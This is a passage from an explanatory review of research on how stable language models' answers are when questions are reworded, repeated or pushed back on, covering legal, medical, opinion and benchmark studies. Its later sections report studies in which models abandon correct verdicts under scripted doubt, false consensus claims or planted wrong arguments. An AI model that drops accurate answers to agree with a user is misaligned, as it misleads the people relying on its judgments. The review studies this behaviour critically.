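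The stability score is somewhat related to how models behave when challenged. Dies and colleagues paired beliefs that had almost equal support but different stability, then challenged the model three times about each. The model's confidence moved more on the less stable belief in 30 of 36 combinations of model and subject, but the differences were small and clearly above zero in only 11. The scores also depend on how support is estimated. A second method ranked the beliefs similarly but put nearly all the scores close to 1. The researchers warn against treating high stability as a goal, because a model's false beliefs can also be very stable.

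### Invented facts and ambiguous names

An earlier study, *Epistemic Familiarity is Associated With Belief Stability in Large Language Models* (Dies, Maynard and colleagues, 2025), used the same three subjects but asked models for answers. In its P-StaT test, a model first judges whether a statement is true, false or neither. It then sees 100 other statements, none of them true of the real world, and judges the original statement again. The retraction rate is the share of true statements that the model accepted the first time but not the second.

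The 100 statements were either familiar fiction, such as Bikini Bottom being in the Pacific Ocean, or invented, such as Norminsk being in Jamoates. Across 21 models with between 3 and 73 billion parameters, the median retraction rate for city locations was 51 or 53 per cent after invented statements, depending on how the researchers made up the names. After fiction it was 27 per cent, or 17 per cent when they used only statements that are true within the fictional world. For word definitions, the corresponding rates were 49 and 67 per cent after invented statements, and 34 and 29 per cent after fiction. None of these statements is evidence against Surat being in India, for example, so the models failed to hold their readings when nothing relevant had changed.

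The researchers also ran a version that used probes, and there the retraction rates stayed below 8 per cent. The models never saw the 100 statements in this version. The researchers changed only the labels they used to train the probe, so the test measures how much the probe changes. The low rates therefore don't show that the models were much steadier internally.

Dies and colleagues don't compare the 21 models by size, so P-StaT isn't evidence for or against the idea that larger models are steadier. To find what the retracted statements had in common, the researchers grouped them by their activations, had Claude Sonnet 4 suggest a theme for each group, and merged similar suggestions by hand. Ambiguous names were a theme in 10 of the 21 models. For example, Lima is both the capital of Peru and a city in Ohio, and "Johnson" could be the dictionary-maker or many other people. Other themes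 were rare concepts (15 models), technical terms (12) and borderline categories, such as whether a violin is "a string" (12).

This is weak evidence that ambiguity causes instability. Claude was prompted to look for features such as ambiguity, rarity and technical language, so these were likely to become the main themes. The counts are also rough. The main summary lists rare concepts in 15 models, but a more detailed table lists rare or archaic words in 19. The researchers also don't report how often the models retracted ambiguous statements compared with clear ones, which would answer the question.

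Judging facts also differs from reading sentiment because it depends on knowledge from outside the sentence. Whether Lima is in Ohio has one right answer once the reader knows which Lima the writer means. With the Nairobi messages, people who understood every word still disagreed about the tone. A larger model may be steadier on facts because it knows more, but that wouldn't necessarily help it choose consistently between two reasonable readings of a message. Of the three subjects, word definitions are probably the closest to sentiment, since they depend on shades of meaning, and model size had little effect on the graded measure for them.

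### The claim that larger models are less reliable

The best-known study of size and reliability, *Larger and more instructable language models become less reliable* (Zhou, Schellaert and colleagues, *Nature*, 2024), seems to contradict the idea that larger models are steadier. It follows several model families as their developers made them larger and tuned them more heavily. It tests whether the models get easy questions right, avoid questions they can't answer, and give the same answer when a question is rephrased.

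The title refers to the first two. The larger and more heavily tuned models still made mistakes on questions that people find easy, so users couldn't identify a safe range of simple tasks. They were also more likely to give a plausible wrong answer where an earlier model would have avoided the question. Andreas Kaltenbrunner, a researcher at the Open University of Catalonia, highlighted this point to the Science Media Centre Spain.

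By contrast, stability across natural phrasings improved as models became larger and more heavily tuned, although some unstable areas remained at every level of difficulty. This result matches what Huang and colleagues found about wording, despite the paper's title. The paper studied size and tuning together, so it can't show how much each contributed.

The finding about avoided questions may also matter for the Nairobi experiment, where four open-weight models lost about half their score because of missing labels. If larger models give plausible wrong answers where smaller ones give none, they answer more often without necessarily reading the text any better.

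Newer and larger models still have some of these problems. In a companion document, Zhou and colleagues collected dozens of examples from models they couldn't include in the paper, among them OpenAI's o1-preview, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and the open-weight LLaMA-3.1-405B. In some of them, answers change with the phrasing, but because the examples were hand-picked, they can't show how often this happens. *Revisiting the Reliability of Language Models in Instruction-Following* (2025) gives figures for models from different families. On one type of instruction, GPT-5's score fell from 96 to 88 per cent under a stricter test of reliability, while Qwen3-32B's fell from 83 to 40 per cent.

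The more recent *Reliability Scales Inversely* (Chakrabarti, 2026) also claims that reliability falls with size, but it studies how answers deteriorate as they get longer. In three model families, larger models began their answers with better knowledge but lost more of it along the way, and their mistakes led to further mistakes more quickly. A larger model can therefore be steadier across prompts than a smaller one but less reliable within a long answer. A sentiment label is only a word or so long, so this problem would probably affect a model's explanation much more than its label, unless the model writes out its reasoning first.

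## Rewording the question without changing its meaning

Huang and colleagues reworded political statements to see whether a model's opinion changed. Four other studies do the same with insurance disputes, exam questions, opinion polls and medical cases. In each, researchers change the wording but not the case, then measure how many verdicts change or how far the score falls. GPT-4 changed its verdict less often than 14 open-weight models in the insurance study, but none of the four studies found that larger models were consistently steadier.

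### Checking that the meaning stayed the same

A paraphrase can shift the meaning slightly. A model may then be right to change its answer, but the test counts the change as instability. This risk is smaller when researchers reword only the question than when they reword the text, because the tone of a message may depend on one word or an emoji.

In *Prompting from the bench*, Purushothama, Min and colleagues (2025) kept the wording of each insurance dispute fixed and wrote nine versions of the question about it.

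*Same Patient, Different Words, Different Diagnosis?* (Alkaeed, Qayyum and colleagues, 2026) reworded the medical cases themselves and did the most checking. GPT-4o-mini wrote ten versions of each of 200 exam questions. Three small models, trained to judge whether one text implies another, then compared each version with its original. A version passed if at least two models gave a probability of 0.85 or more that each text implied the other. This is stricter than measuring similarity, since "patient has chest pain" and "patient denies chest pain" can score as highly similar. Of the 2,000 versions, 1,776 passed. Two judge models and a clinician reviewed those, and the clinician's final decisions left 1,761.

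The clinician didn't review the 224 versions that failed the first filter. If the filtering models rejected some sound versions because they misread them, the remaining versions are easier for language models, and the study understates how unstable the tested models are.

The checks in the other two studies were lighter. Alhetelah and Ahmad (2026), in *Measuring LLMs’ Sensitivity to Paraphrased Opinion Prompt*, had GPT-4o-mini write five paraphrases of each of 200 opinion questions. One author reviewed all the paraphrases, and about 7 per cent needed small corrections. The printed example still looks doubtful as a paraphrase. The original asks whether higher education should be free for students, and the paraphrase asks whether it would be fair to make university accessible "without financial burden". Someone who thinks free university is fair but unwise could answer no to the original and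 yes to the paraphrase, as could someone who wants grants for poor students instead of free places for everyone.

Kostić, Fallon and colleagues (2026), in *Same Meaning, Different Scores*, relied on instructions and grammar rules to preserve meaning. Llama-3.3-70B replaced words with synonyms or rearranged sentences, and the researchers report no human check of the results. In their example, the correct answer to a multiple-choice question about the psychologist Abraham Maslow changes from "Hierarchy of needs" to "Ladder of necessities". Only the first is the name of Maslow's theory, so a model that misses the reworded answer may have lost a useful clue rather than changed its reading.

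### One insurance dispute, nine questions

American courts often interpret a contract or law by its "ordinary meaning", the way ordinary English speakers would understand it. The federal judge Kevin Newsom has asked chatbots what "landscaping" and "physically restrained" mean, reasoning that they have learned from a vast amount of everyday writing. Purushothama and colleagues tested whether such training is enough to identify ordinary meaning, using 138 short disputes based on real insurance policies.

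In one scenario, Steve's insurance policy covers car accessories while they are in or on the car, and an accident damages the GPS unit inside. The researchers asked each model to consider how ordinary speakers would understand "accessory" and decide whether Steve was covered. They tested GPT-4 and 14 open-weight models with up to 70 billion parameters, from the Llama, OLMo, Mistral, Gemma and GPT-2 families. They used the probabilities each model gave to "yes" and "no" as the first word of its answer, so random sampling did not affect the results.

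The table shows the nine questions in shortened form. For each dispute, the researchers found the verdict a model gave most often across the nine questions. The last column, calculated from their counts, shows how often each question produced the opposite verdict.

| Question | Answer if Steve is covered | Verdicts against the model's own majority |
|---|---|---|
| Is Steve covered, yes or no? | yes | 9% |
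| Is Steve covered, no or yes? | yes | 13% |
| Is Steve not covered? | no | 24% |
| Options: A. not covered, B. covered | B | 24% |
| Do you agree that Steve is covered? | yes | 24% |
| Options: A. covered, B. not covered | A | 39% |
| Do you disagree that Steve is not covered? | yes | 44% |
| Do you agree that Steve is not covered? | no | 50% |
| Do you disagree that Steve is covered? | no | 61% |

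A model gave the same verdict on all nine questions in only 9 of 2,070 combinations of model and dispute, and five of those 9 involved GPT-4. When Llama 70B was asked to agree or disagree that the policyholder was not covered, rather than that the policyholder was covered, its share of "covered" verdicts changed by 44 percentage points before instruction tuning and 46 after.

These figures exaggerate how much harmless rewording matters. Three of the nine questions reverse the right answer and a fourth reverses it twice, so these four also test whether a model can follow a negation. The small Gemma and Qwen models often failed to do that with political statements. People also find such questions hard, because "No" in reply to "Is Steve not covered?" could mean that he is covered or that he isn't. Purushothama and colleagues acknowledge this difficulty for the double negative, but they have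 no human answers to the nine wordings for comparison.

Still, some changes without negation had an effect. When choosing between two options, models went against their own majority answer 39 per cent of the time if "covered" came first and 24 per cent if it came second.

### Size and tuning in the insurance study

The published counts also show how often each model's answer differed from its own majority answer. Most of the open-weight models come in two versions, before and after instruction tuning.

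| Model | Before tuning | After tuning |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 1B | 29% | 44% |
| Llama 3B | 41% | 38% |
| Llama 8B | 33% | 23% |
| Llama 70B | 33% | 29% |
| OLMo 7B | 34% | 35% |
| Gemma 7B | 33% | 25% |
| Ministral 8B | not tested | 30% |
| GPT-4 | not tested | 18% |

GPT-2, by far the oldest model, reached 37 per cent. The highest possible value is 44 per cent, which a program would get by always answering "yes", or "A" when given options. Tuned Llama 1B behaved much like that program: its answers split five to four on 129 of the 138 disputes.

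Size made no consistent difference. Among the tuned Llama models, the 8B version changed least, followed by the 70B version and then the two smaller ones. The untuned versions show no trend with size. Tuning reduced the changes in four of six pairs, but the two largest improvements are doubtful. When asked the plain yes-or-no question, tuned Llama 8B answered "not covered" for every dispute, and tuned Gemma 7B answered "covered" for 131 of them. Purushothama and colleagues compare such models to stopped clocks. These two models may have been steadier partly because their answers depended little on the dispute.

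GPT-4's lead over untuned Llama 70B disappears without the four questions that caused the most trouble. When the researchers left those out, GPT-4 gave a unanimous verdict on 92 disputes, untuned Llama 70B on 95, and tuned Llama 70B on only 21. On most of the other disputes, one of the tuned model's five verdicts differed from the rest. "Is Steve not covered?" shifted that model's probabilities more than any other wording, so the model probably reversed yes and no on that question.

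Size mattered more for agreement with people. An earlier study had asked about 1,340 Americans to judge the same disputes and collected roughly 30 answers for each. Purushothama and colleagues calculated R², the share of the variation in people's answers that a model's probabilities account for. With the best wording for each model, GPT-4 reached 0.60 and tuned Llama 70B reached 0.52, while no other model passed 0.27. With a different wording, tuned Llama 70B's probabilities were negatively correlated with people's answers.

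Even GPT-4 matched the human majority on only 83 per cent of disputes, despite a cut-off between "covered" and "not covered" chosen to fit the human data. Always answering "covered" would have scored 61 per cent. In one dispute, a sculptor filled her bath with paint and the bath cracked, ruining her walls. GPT-4 strongly favoured paying her claim for "escape of water", but only 17 per cent of people thought she was covered.

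Purushothama and colleagues conclude that judges shouldn't settle questions of meaning by asking a chatbot, partly because a party to a dispute could reword the question until it got the answer it wanted. Their evidence supports this for the models they tested, which are old or only lightly tuned. They also describe, without giving figures, a follow-up by Petersen, Purushothama and Schneider (2026), in which GPT-5 with reasoning switched on was relatively robust to rewording but still didn't track human judgments well. If the result holds up, extra reasoning can remove much of the effect of wording without making a model interpret text as ordinary people do.

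Some of the changed answers in studies like these may also come from chance. *LLMs Provide Unstable Answers to Legal Questions* (Blair-Stanek and Van Durme, 2025) found that GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 and Gemini 1.5 sometimes named a different winner when asked the same legal question twice at temperature zero. None of the four rewording studies measured how often this happened and subtracted it from its results. The problem mainly affects models that researchers reach through a company's service, such as GPT-4, because researchers can read an open-weight model's probabilities directly.

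### Synonyms and benchmark scores

Kostić and colleagues tested 23 models with 0.3 to 235 billion parameters on three benchmarks. MMLU is a multiple-choice test of general knowledge. In SQuAD, a model has to find an answer in a Wikipedia passage. In AMEGA, it writes answers about clinical cases, and a judge model scores those answers out of 50.

Replacing words with synonyms lowered scores more than restructuring sentences did. On MMLU, the average drop was 7.7 percentage points for synonyms and 1.6 for restructuring. The gap was smaller on SQuAD (3.4 points against 2.7) and AMEGA (1.3 against 0.5). Kostić and colleagues take this as a sign that models depend more on surface wording than on grammar. But replacing words is also more likely to change the meaning, as the Maslow example shows, and nobody can separate the two explanations without a human check.

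The effect of model size changed direction between benchmarks. On MMLU, larger models lost more points when synonyms replaced the original words (a correlation of 0.84 between size and points lost). On SQuAD and AMEGA, they lost fewer (correlations of −0.47 and −0.67). Kostić and colleagues conclude that larger models can be less robust than smaller ones.

That conclusion is too strong for MMLU, where small models scored too close to chance for rewording to lower their scores much. Guessing among four options gets about 25 per cent, and Llama-3.2-1B scored 25.7 per cent on the original questions. A fairer comparison subtracts the 25 points expected by chance from each model's original score and calculates what share of the remainder the model lost after rewording.

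| Model | Original score | Points lost to synonyms | Share of score above guessing lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-235B | 85.5% | 9.4 | 16% |
| Qwen3-4B | 66.0% | 9.7 | 24% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 80.4% | 9.3 | 17% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 58.0% | 7.0 | 21% |
| Gemma-3-27B | 76.5% | 9.5 | 18% |
| Gemma-3-1B | 38.8% | 2.7 | 20% |
| GPT-5-mini | 80.0% | 9.3 | 17% |
| GPT-5-nano | 69.6% | 10.2 | 23% |

Measured this way, the larger model in each pair lost slightly less, although the difference between the two Gemma models is negligible.

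SQuAD is closer to sentiment labelling because the model has to read a given text. Larger models did better there, but the difference was mostly between the smallest models and the rest. When sentence structure changed, the three models with about a billion parameters or fewer lost between 3.9 and 5.8 points of F1. All the others, including models with 3 or 4 billion parameters, lost between 1.7 and 3.3.

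Proprietary models did no better than large open-weight ones. On MMLU, the six proprietary models lost 7.8 to 10.2 points when questions were reworded with synonyms, while the eight open-weight models with at least 20 billion parameters lost 8.4 to 9.7. The proprietary models were all cheaper versions, such as GPT-4.1-mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash, so the comparison leaves out the companies' best systems.

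All these figures are drops in score, so they leave out changes that cancel out, as differences in F1 do.

### Opinion questions in different words

Alhetelah and Ahmad asked five models to answer each version of their 200 questions with "Yes", "No" or "Neither", at temperature zero. The questions cover technology, public policy, work and education. The consistency rate is the share of a question's paraphrases that got the most common answer.

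DeepSeek Reasoner, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Claude 3.7 Sonnet all had rates of about 90 or 91 per cent, so on average one paraphrase in ten got a different answer from the rest. GPT-3.5 Turbo and LLaMA 3 70B were somewhat less consistent. Cohen's kappa between the answers to the originals and their paraphrases shows a much wider gap:

| Model | Kappa |
|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 0.67 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 0.64 |
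| DeepSeek Reasoner | 0.64 |
| LLaMA 3 70B | 0.31 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 0.31 |

Alhetelah and Ahmad interpret the low kappas as greater sensitivity to wording, but these scores could also come from one-sided answers. GPT-3.5 Turbo and LLaMA 3 70B agreed on 93 per cent of the prompts, which would be likely if both answered "Yes" to nearly everything. A model that answers "Yes" 90 per cent of the time and repeats its answer on 87.5 per cent of paraphrases has a kappa of only 0.31. The paper doesn't report how often each model gave each answer, so this is only a possibility.

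The same gap in reporting affects Claude, which agreed with the other models on only 33 to 48 per cent of prompts. Its consistency could have come from often answering "Neither".

Alhetelah and Ahmad suggest that alignment and reasoning design matter more than size, but their data can't establish this because they list a parameter count for only one of the five models. The results do show that proprietary models don't always outperform open-weight ones, since GPT-3.5 Turbo did no better than LLaMA 3 70B.

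### The worst case among several wordings

An average change rate can hide the risk to an individual. A doctor or patient usually asks once, in their own words, and wants to know whether some other reasonable wording would have produced a different answer. Alkaeed and colleagues therefore add a worst-case measure. Let s be 1 when a model answers a version of a question correctly and 0 when it doesn't. For each question,

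worst-case instability = highest s over all versions − lowest s over all versions

Worst-case instability is 1 for a question if the model is right on some versions and wrong on others, and 0 if it is always right or always wrong. If a model answers the original and eight of its nine rewordings correctly, its change rate is 11 per cent, but its worst-case instability is 1. The average over all questions is the share that the model can get right or wrong depending on the wording.

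The study tested 16 open-weight models with 1.5 to 8 billion parameters, some general and some with extra medical training. On average, 7 to 17 per cent of rewordings changed a model's answer. In the worst case, answers changed on 15 to 37 per cent of questions. Recasting the question tended to change the most answers, and replacing clinical terms with everyday ones also changed many. Spelling out abbreviations or switching between active and passive usually changed fewer.

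On one of the two question sets, LLaMA-3.1-8B changed its answer for 7 per cent of rewordings, and it changed its answer at least once for 20 per cent of the questions. If every rewording had carried the same independent risk, that share would have been nearly half. So the changes seem to be concentrated in a minority of questions.

The worst-case measure can only rise as researchers add wordings, so results from studies with different numbers of wordings aren't comparable. It also ignores switches from one wrong answer to another, which favours weak models. On the harder question set, Qwen2.5-1.5B had the lowest worst-case instability (15 per cent) but answered only 29 per cent of the original questions correctly. The most accurate model, Qwen3-8B-Biomedical, got 72 per cent right and had the highest worst-case instability (37 per cent).

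Medical training made no consistent difference to stability. Alkaeed and colleagues compared seven pairs of general and medical models on both question sets. Only one of the 14 differences in change rate was statistically significant, and in that pair the medical model was less stable.

Compressing an open-weight model can also make its readings less stable. The main results come from models compressed to 4 bits per parameter to save memory. The researchers reran eight of them at 16 bits and found that worst-case instability was higher in the compressed version in 13 of 16 comparisons, and about 3 points higher on average across all 16. For LLaMA-3.1-8B on the easier set, compression raised it from 12 to 20 per cent. Small open-weight models often run in compressed form on ordinary computers, so their users may see more instability than a test of the full model would show.

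### Which models changed less

| Study | Larger models compared with smaller ones | Proprietary models compared with open-weight ones |
|---|---|---|
| Purushothama and colleagues | No consistent difference | GPT-4 changed less over all nine questions, but about as much as untuned Llama 70B without the four hardest |
| Kostić and colleagues | Lost more points on MMLU, but a similar or smaller share of their score above guessing; lost less on SQuAD and AMEGA | Changed about equally, when compared with large open-weight models |
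| Alhetelah and Ahmad | Can't be compared, because most sizes are missing | Mixed: Claude and Gemini changed less than LLaMA 3 70B, but GPT-3.5 Turbo didn't |
| Alkaeed and colleagues | No consistent difference between 1.5 and 8 billion parameters | No proprietary models tested |

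## Asking again and pushing back

In several tests, small models were at least as consistent as large ones when researchers repeated a question word for word. But even frontier models often abandon an answer when someone disagrees with it, and some of the models that are most consistent when a question is repeated are also the most easily swayed by disagreement.

### Repeating the question word for word

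In *Evaluating the Reliability and Fidelity of Automated Judgment Systems*, Biskupski and Kleber (2026) tested judge models, which grade or classify text. Most of the 534 items were replies from other language models, and the judges gave each item one of two verdicts, such as "harmful" or "not harmful". Biskupski and Kleber ran 12 judges five times at temperature zero, with three prompts. Agreement between runs never fell below 95.54 per cent. The open-weight Gemma2 9B was steadier than GPT-4o and the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.3.

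Biskupski and Kleber had already narrowed 37 models to those 12 judges by dropping any that were too inaccurate, too slow or unable to follow the answer format. Qwen2.5 7B was the only one left with 8 billion parameters or fewer. Their result therefore applies to small models that are good at the task.

Carandang, Araña and colleagues (2025), in *Are LLMs reliable?*, included much smaller models. They had each of 12 models write notes on 112 role-played medical consultations, ten times per consultation, with randomness set as low as possible. The table shows nine of them. The second column gives the share of pairs of notes that were identical, and the third gives how close the notes came to an expert's, on a scale up to 100. Both are medians over the consultations.

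| Model | Identical pairs | Closeness to expert's note |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 100% | 80.5 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 100% | 83.9 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 36% | 83.7 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 80% | 85.9 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 22% | 86.7 |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 100% | 85.6 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0% | 86.5 |
| GPT-4o | 0% | 87.0 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 0% | 87.3 |

The two smallest Llama models and the proprietary Claude 3.5 Haiku repeated themselves exactly. The smallest Llama was consistent but also the least accurate of the 12 models. GPT-4o hardly ever wrote the same note twice, yet its notes scored 97.5 out of 100 for similarity in meaning to each other, and every model scored above 96. Most of the variation was probably in phrasing, although similarity scores can stay high even when a negation changes the meaning.

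A third study is closer to sentiment labelling because the model has to judge how a piece of writing affects somebody. Chen, Chen and Li (2026), in *Do LLMs Change Their Minds Like Humans?*, used a Reddit forum where people post an opinion, invite objections and mark the replies that changed their view. Eight models played the original poster and decided whether each reply would change "their" view. Chen and colleagues ran the whole test three times at a temperature of 0.1 and calculated Fleiss' kappa, which corrects for chance agreement:

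| Model | Weights | Kappa over three runs |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | proprietary | 0.900 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | open | 0.890 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | open | 0.888 |
| Gemini-2.5-Flash-Lite | proprietary | 0.888 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | open | 0.875 |
| GPT-5.5 | proprietary | 0.835 |
| GLM-4.7 | open | 0.739 |
| MiniMax-M2.5 | open | 0.438 |

Neither capability nor open weights predicts how the models rank for consistency across runs. GPT-5.5, by far the more capable of the two OpenAI models here, was less consistent than GPT-4o-mini and three open-weight models. MiniMax-M2.5 gave the same verdict in all three runs on only 58.5 per cent of replies.

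Steadiness wasn't associated with accuracy either. GPT-4o-mini's readings agreed least with what the posters had reported (a kappa of 0.079), and GPT-5.5's agreed most, though only slightly (0.178).

### Why a model may repeat itself exactly

At temperature zero, a model picks the most probable next piece of text at every step. Suppose one model gives "negative" a probability of 51 per cent and "neutral" 49 per cent, while another gives them 99 and 1 per cent. Both will answer "negative" every time, so repeating the question doesn't show how close the first model was to answering "neutral". At a temperature of 1, where the model picks each answer as often as its probability implies, two runs of the first model would match about half the time, and two runs of the second would match 98 per cent of the time.

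*The Coin Flip Judge?* (Yagubyan, 2026) measured this effect. For each of 29 tasks, GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4.1-mini (the OpenAI model in the Mexican election study) picked the better of two answers 50 times. At a temperature of 1, they went against their most common verdict in 13.3 and 13.9 per cent of runs. In a shorter test at temperature zero, the rates fell to 2.8 and 7.9 per cent. Some of the remaining inconsistency may come from the order of the two answers, which Yagubyan varied at random in the main test, and some from tiny rounding differences in OpenAI's computers.

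Rounding differences matter only when two options are almost equally probable. That can happen only once in a one-word label but hundreds of times in a clinical note, where one different word can alter everything after it. This helps explain why GPT-4o's notes kept changing while short verdicts stayed the same. It doesn't explain why the two Claude models, run with the same settings, produced identical notes 100 and 0 per cent of the time.

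Biskupski and Kleber offer two guesses about why their smaller judges were steadier, but they tested neither. Having fewer parameters may limit how much a model's output can vary, or small models may respond more strongly to a low temperature. If the second guess is right, small models' advantage could shrink or disappear at the temperatures people normally use.

A model can also repeat its answer more easily when it has fewer answers to choose from. In the Nairobi and Mexican data, people often disagreed about whether a text was neutral, but a test with two verdicts has no neutral option. GPT-4o-mini and two open-weight judges sometimes answered "somewhat similar" when Biskupski and Kleber allowed only "similar" and "not similar". Making a model choose between two answers can make it look more certain than it is if it leans the same way every time.

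Biskupski and Kleber also had six models review their own verdicts and correct any errors, and nearly all of them got worse. F1 fell by only 0.01 for GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini and Gemini 1.5 Flash, and fell most for Qwen2.5 7B and Gemma2 9B. Gemma2 9B was steadier than GPT-4o when it judged an item afresh, but its F1 fell more when it reviewed its own verdicts.

### Pushing back on a verdict

Repeating a question adds no information, so any change in the answer is noise. Pushback at least shows that somebody disagrees, and sometimes includes a reason. A model that changes its verdict because of a good argument isn't unstable, but a user's doubtful tone shouldn't change the verdict unless it prompts the model to find a real mistake.

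*Jagged Judges* (2026), a study from Meta, measured both kinds of change on the same items. Its nine judges were all proprietary frontier models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI. They did 14 tasks, such as deciding whether a reply was harmful, whether a comment was toxic, whether a person or an AI wrote a passage, and how much a political answer hedged. Half the tasks had two possible verdicts. The other half used a scale from 1 to 5, and only a move of at least two points counted as a change. For most of the tasks, the researchers picked borderline items.

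They first made three trivial changes. They repeated the request ten times, added a random string of characters that the model was told to ignore, and swapped the order of two opposing arguments. On average, each judge changed between 2 and 9 per cent of its verdicts.

Then they challenged the verdicts with four scripts:

1. expressing mild doubt
2. giving a counterargument
3. appealing to an expert's authority
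4. claiming that three independent reviewers all disagreed, with an argument from each

They tried each script once and also repeated it for ten rounds. A fifth test rotated through all four.

The paper reports that static pushback changed 25 to 71 per cent of verdicts. That range matches the results for tasks with two verdicts when a false claim of consensus was repeated for ten rounds, with the lowest figure for toxic comments and the highest for spotting AI writing. Across all scripts and tasks, the averages ran from 2 to 71 per cent. Comparing 25–71 per cent directly with 2–9 per cent would be misleading, because the first range is across tasks and the second is across models.

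It is fairer to compare individual models. After a single scripted challenge, GPT-5 changed 32 per cent of its verdicts and Claude 4.6 Sonnet 26 per cent, five to eight times as many as after trivial changes. Grok-4.1 changed 9 per cent and Gemini 3.1 Pro 7 per cent, slightly more than after trivial changes.

The next table shows how often each model changed its verdict when the same request was repeated and after ten rounds of pressure. The last column, calculated from the published results for each task, also includes pressure that adapted to the judge's replies.

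| Model | Reasoning switched on | Changed on repeats | Changed under sustained pressure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 4.6 Opus | no | 1.1% | 49% |
| Claude 4.6 Sonnet | no | 2.1% | 49% |
| Grok-4.1 | no | 3.1% | 35% |
| GPT-5.4 | no | 3.7% | 41% |
| GPT-5 | no | 4.6% | 58% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | yes | 5.3% | 20% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | yes | 6.1% | 21% |
| GPT-5.2 | no | 6.4% | 30% |
| Grok-4.1 Reasoning | yes | 11.7% | 19% |

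The four models that were least consistent when asked again were the four that kept their verdicts best under pressure. The contrast is clearest in Claude 4.6 Opus, which was the steadiest of the nine under trivial changes but, according to the paper, changed 44 per cent of its verdicts under sustained pressure. The table gives 49 per cent, probably because it averages the results differently.

Reasoning may explain part of this pattern. All three models that reasoned before answering changed about a fifth of their verdicts under pressure, while the other six changed between 30 and 58 per cent. Grok-4.1, the only model tested both ways, changed fewer verdicts under pressure with reasoning but was less consistent when asked again. Writing out its reasoning creates more opportunities for random variation to change a model's verdict, but it may also give the model grounds to defend it. A comparison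 within one model can't establish this, but the OpenAI and Claude models might also have changed fewer verdicts under pressure with reasoning switched on.

How often judges changed their answers also depended on the form of the answer. After one expression of mild doubt, judges changed 14.0 per cent of their two-way verdicts but only 0.5 per cent of their ratings on the scale. After ten rounds of the claimed consensus, the figures were 43.5 and 39.6 per cent. Judges with two options tended to switch at once or not at all, whereas ratings shifted gradually. Sentiment labelling with a neutral option falls between the two, because a judge under pressure could move from "negative" to "neutral" without going as far as "positive".

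All these rates depend on the choice of items. When the researchers repeated one harmfulness task on 100 randomly chosen items, the scripts changed 12 to 20 per cent of verdicts, compared with 18 to 29 per cent on the original items. Borderline items are more relevant to ambiguous text, and verdicts changed more often on items on which human annotators had disagreed. On nearly every task, pressure that adapted to the judge's replies changed more verdicts than the scripts did.

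### Whether the changes were mistakes

Five of the six datasets in *Jagged Judges* have reference labels. Between 56 and 63 per cent of the verdict changes under scripted pressure moved away from the reference label, so pushback made the judges less accurate overall. For example, if 30 of 100 two-way verdicts change and 60 per cent of those changes are for the worse, 18 right verdicts become wrong and 12 wrong ones become right, so accuracy falls by 6 percentage points.

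The paper takes this as a sign that sycophancy, the tendency to agree with whoever is talking, overrides honest reconsideration. The percentage alone doesn't show that. If a judge starts out right on 60 per cent of items and then changes its verdicts at random, about 60 per cent of its changes will be for the worse. If it starts out right on 80 per cent and 60 per cent of its changes are for the worse, it has given up its wrong verdicts more readily than its right ones, and the pushback has had some of the effect of a useful review. To tell these cases apart, we need to know each judge's accuracy before the pushback.

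The scripts also differ in how a sensible judge should respond. The mild-doubt script gives no argument, so it's the clearest test of whether a verdict holds when nothing relevant changes. If three independent reviewers really did agree, that would be evidence, and a human judge might reasonably defer to it. The researchers didn't give people the same test, so it's unclear whether people would have changed their verdicts less often.

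### Arguments against correct answers

In *Who Flips?*, Nikeghbal, Kargaran and colleagues (2026) removed most of the social pressure but kept the argument. They used 2,052 multiple-choice questions from MMLU, a general-knowledge test. For each question, they first had a model write an argument for a wrong option. In a fresh session, the same model answered the question normally. If it answered correctly, they showed it the argument, introduced only as reasoning that supported another choice, and had it answer again. They ran everything at temperature zero with reasoning switched off.

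They call their seven models "frontier", but six are open-weight and two of those have fewer than 9 billion parameters. The table shows how often each model abandoned a correct answer after seeing three kinds of argument: its own argument presented anonymously, its own argument labelled as its earlier work, and the most effective argument any model had written for that question.

| Model | Own argument, anonymous | Own argument, labelled | Most effective argument |
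|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 97.3% | 97.8% | 99.9% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 75.8% | 80.4% | 94.1% |
| Qwen3.5-4B | 64.3% | 83.0% | 84.0% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 39.3% | 54.3% | 69.4% |
| GPT-5.1 (proprietary) | 23.4% | 30.4% | 23.6% |
| Gemma-4-26B | 23.0% | 24.0% | 31.2% |
| Qwen3.5-35B | 17.5% | 20.3% | 28.1% |

Size made a large difference within the Qwen family, but Llama-3.3-70B gave way almost twice as often as Qwen3.5-9B, a newer model about one-eighth its size. The steadiest model, Qwen3.5-35B, is built from many specialised parts and, as its full name indicates, uses only about 3 billion of its 35 billion parameters at a time, fewer than Qwen3.5-4B. Its steadiness may come from its total number of parameters or from its training.

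GPT-5.1 did no better than the two best open-weight models when each faced its own arguments, but it did better than both against the most effective arguments. The researchers had selected those arguments by how many of these same models they flipped, so most models' flip rates were bound to rise, yet GPT-5.1's barely did. In the tests with other models' arguments, the model being challenged accounted for 77 per cent of the variation and the model that wrote the argument for 12 per cent.

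Nikeghbal and colleagues challenged only correct answers, using wrong arguments, so their results don't show whether the steadier models would accept a good argument against a wrong answer.

The subject also mattered. Averaged over the models, wrong arguments succeeded 81 per cent of the time on questions about moral disputes and 21 per cent on elementary mathematics. Nikeghbal and colleagues suggest that plausible counterarguments are easier to construct for questions that call for interpretation. Judging sentiment is much more like judging a moral dispute than doing elementary mathematics, so models may well be easy to talk out of a reading of an ambiguous message.

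Together, the two studies count against a strong claim that frontier models are stable. They don't settle how frontier models compare with small open-weight ones, because *Jagged Judges* tests no open-weight models and *Who Flips?* tests only one proprietary model, from 2025. Their percentages aren't comparable either, since *Jagged Judges* challenged borderline verdicts and *Who Flips?* challenged correct answers to exam questions. *Who Flips?* does suggest that small models, especially older ones, can be very easy to talk out of a correct answer, a weakness that the repetition tests don't reveal.

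### Steady models that disagree with each other

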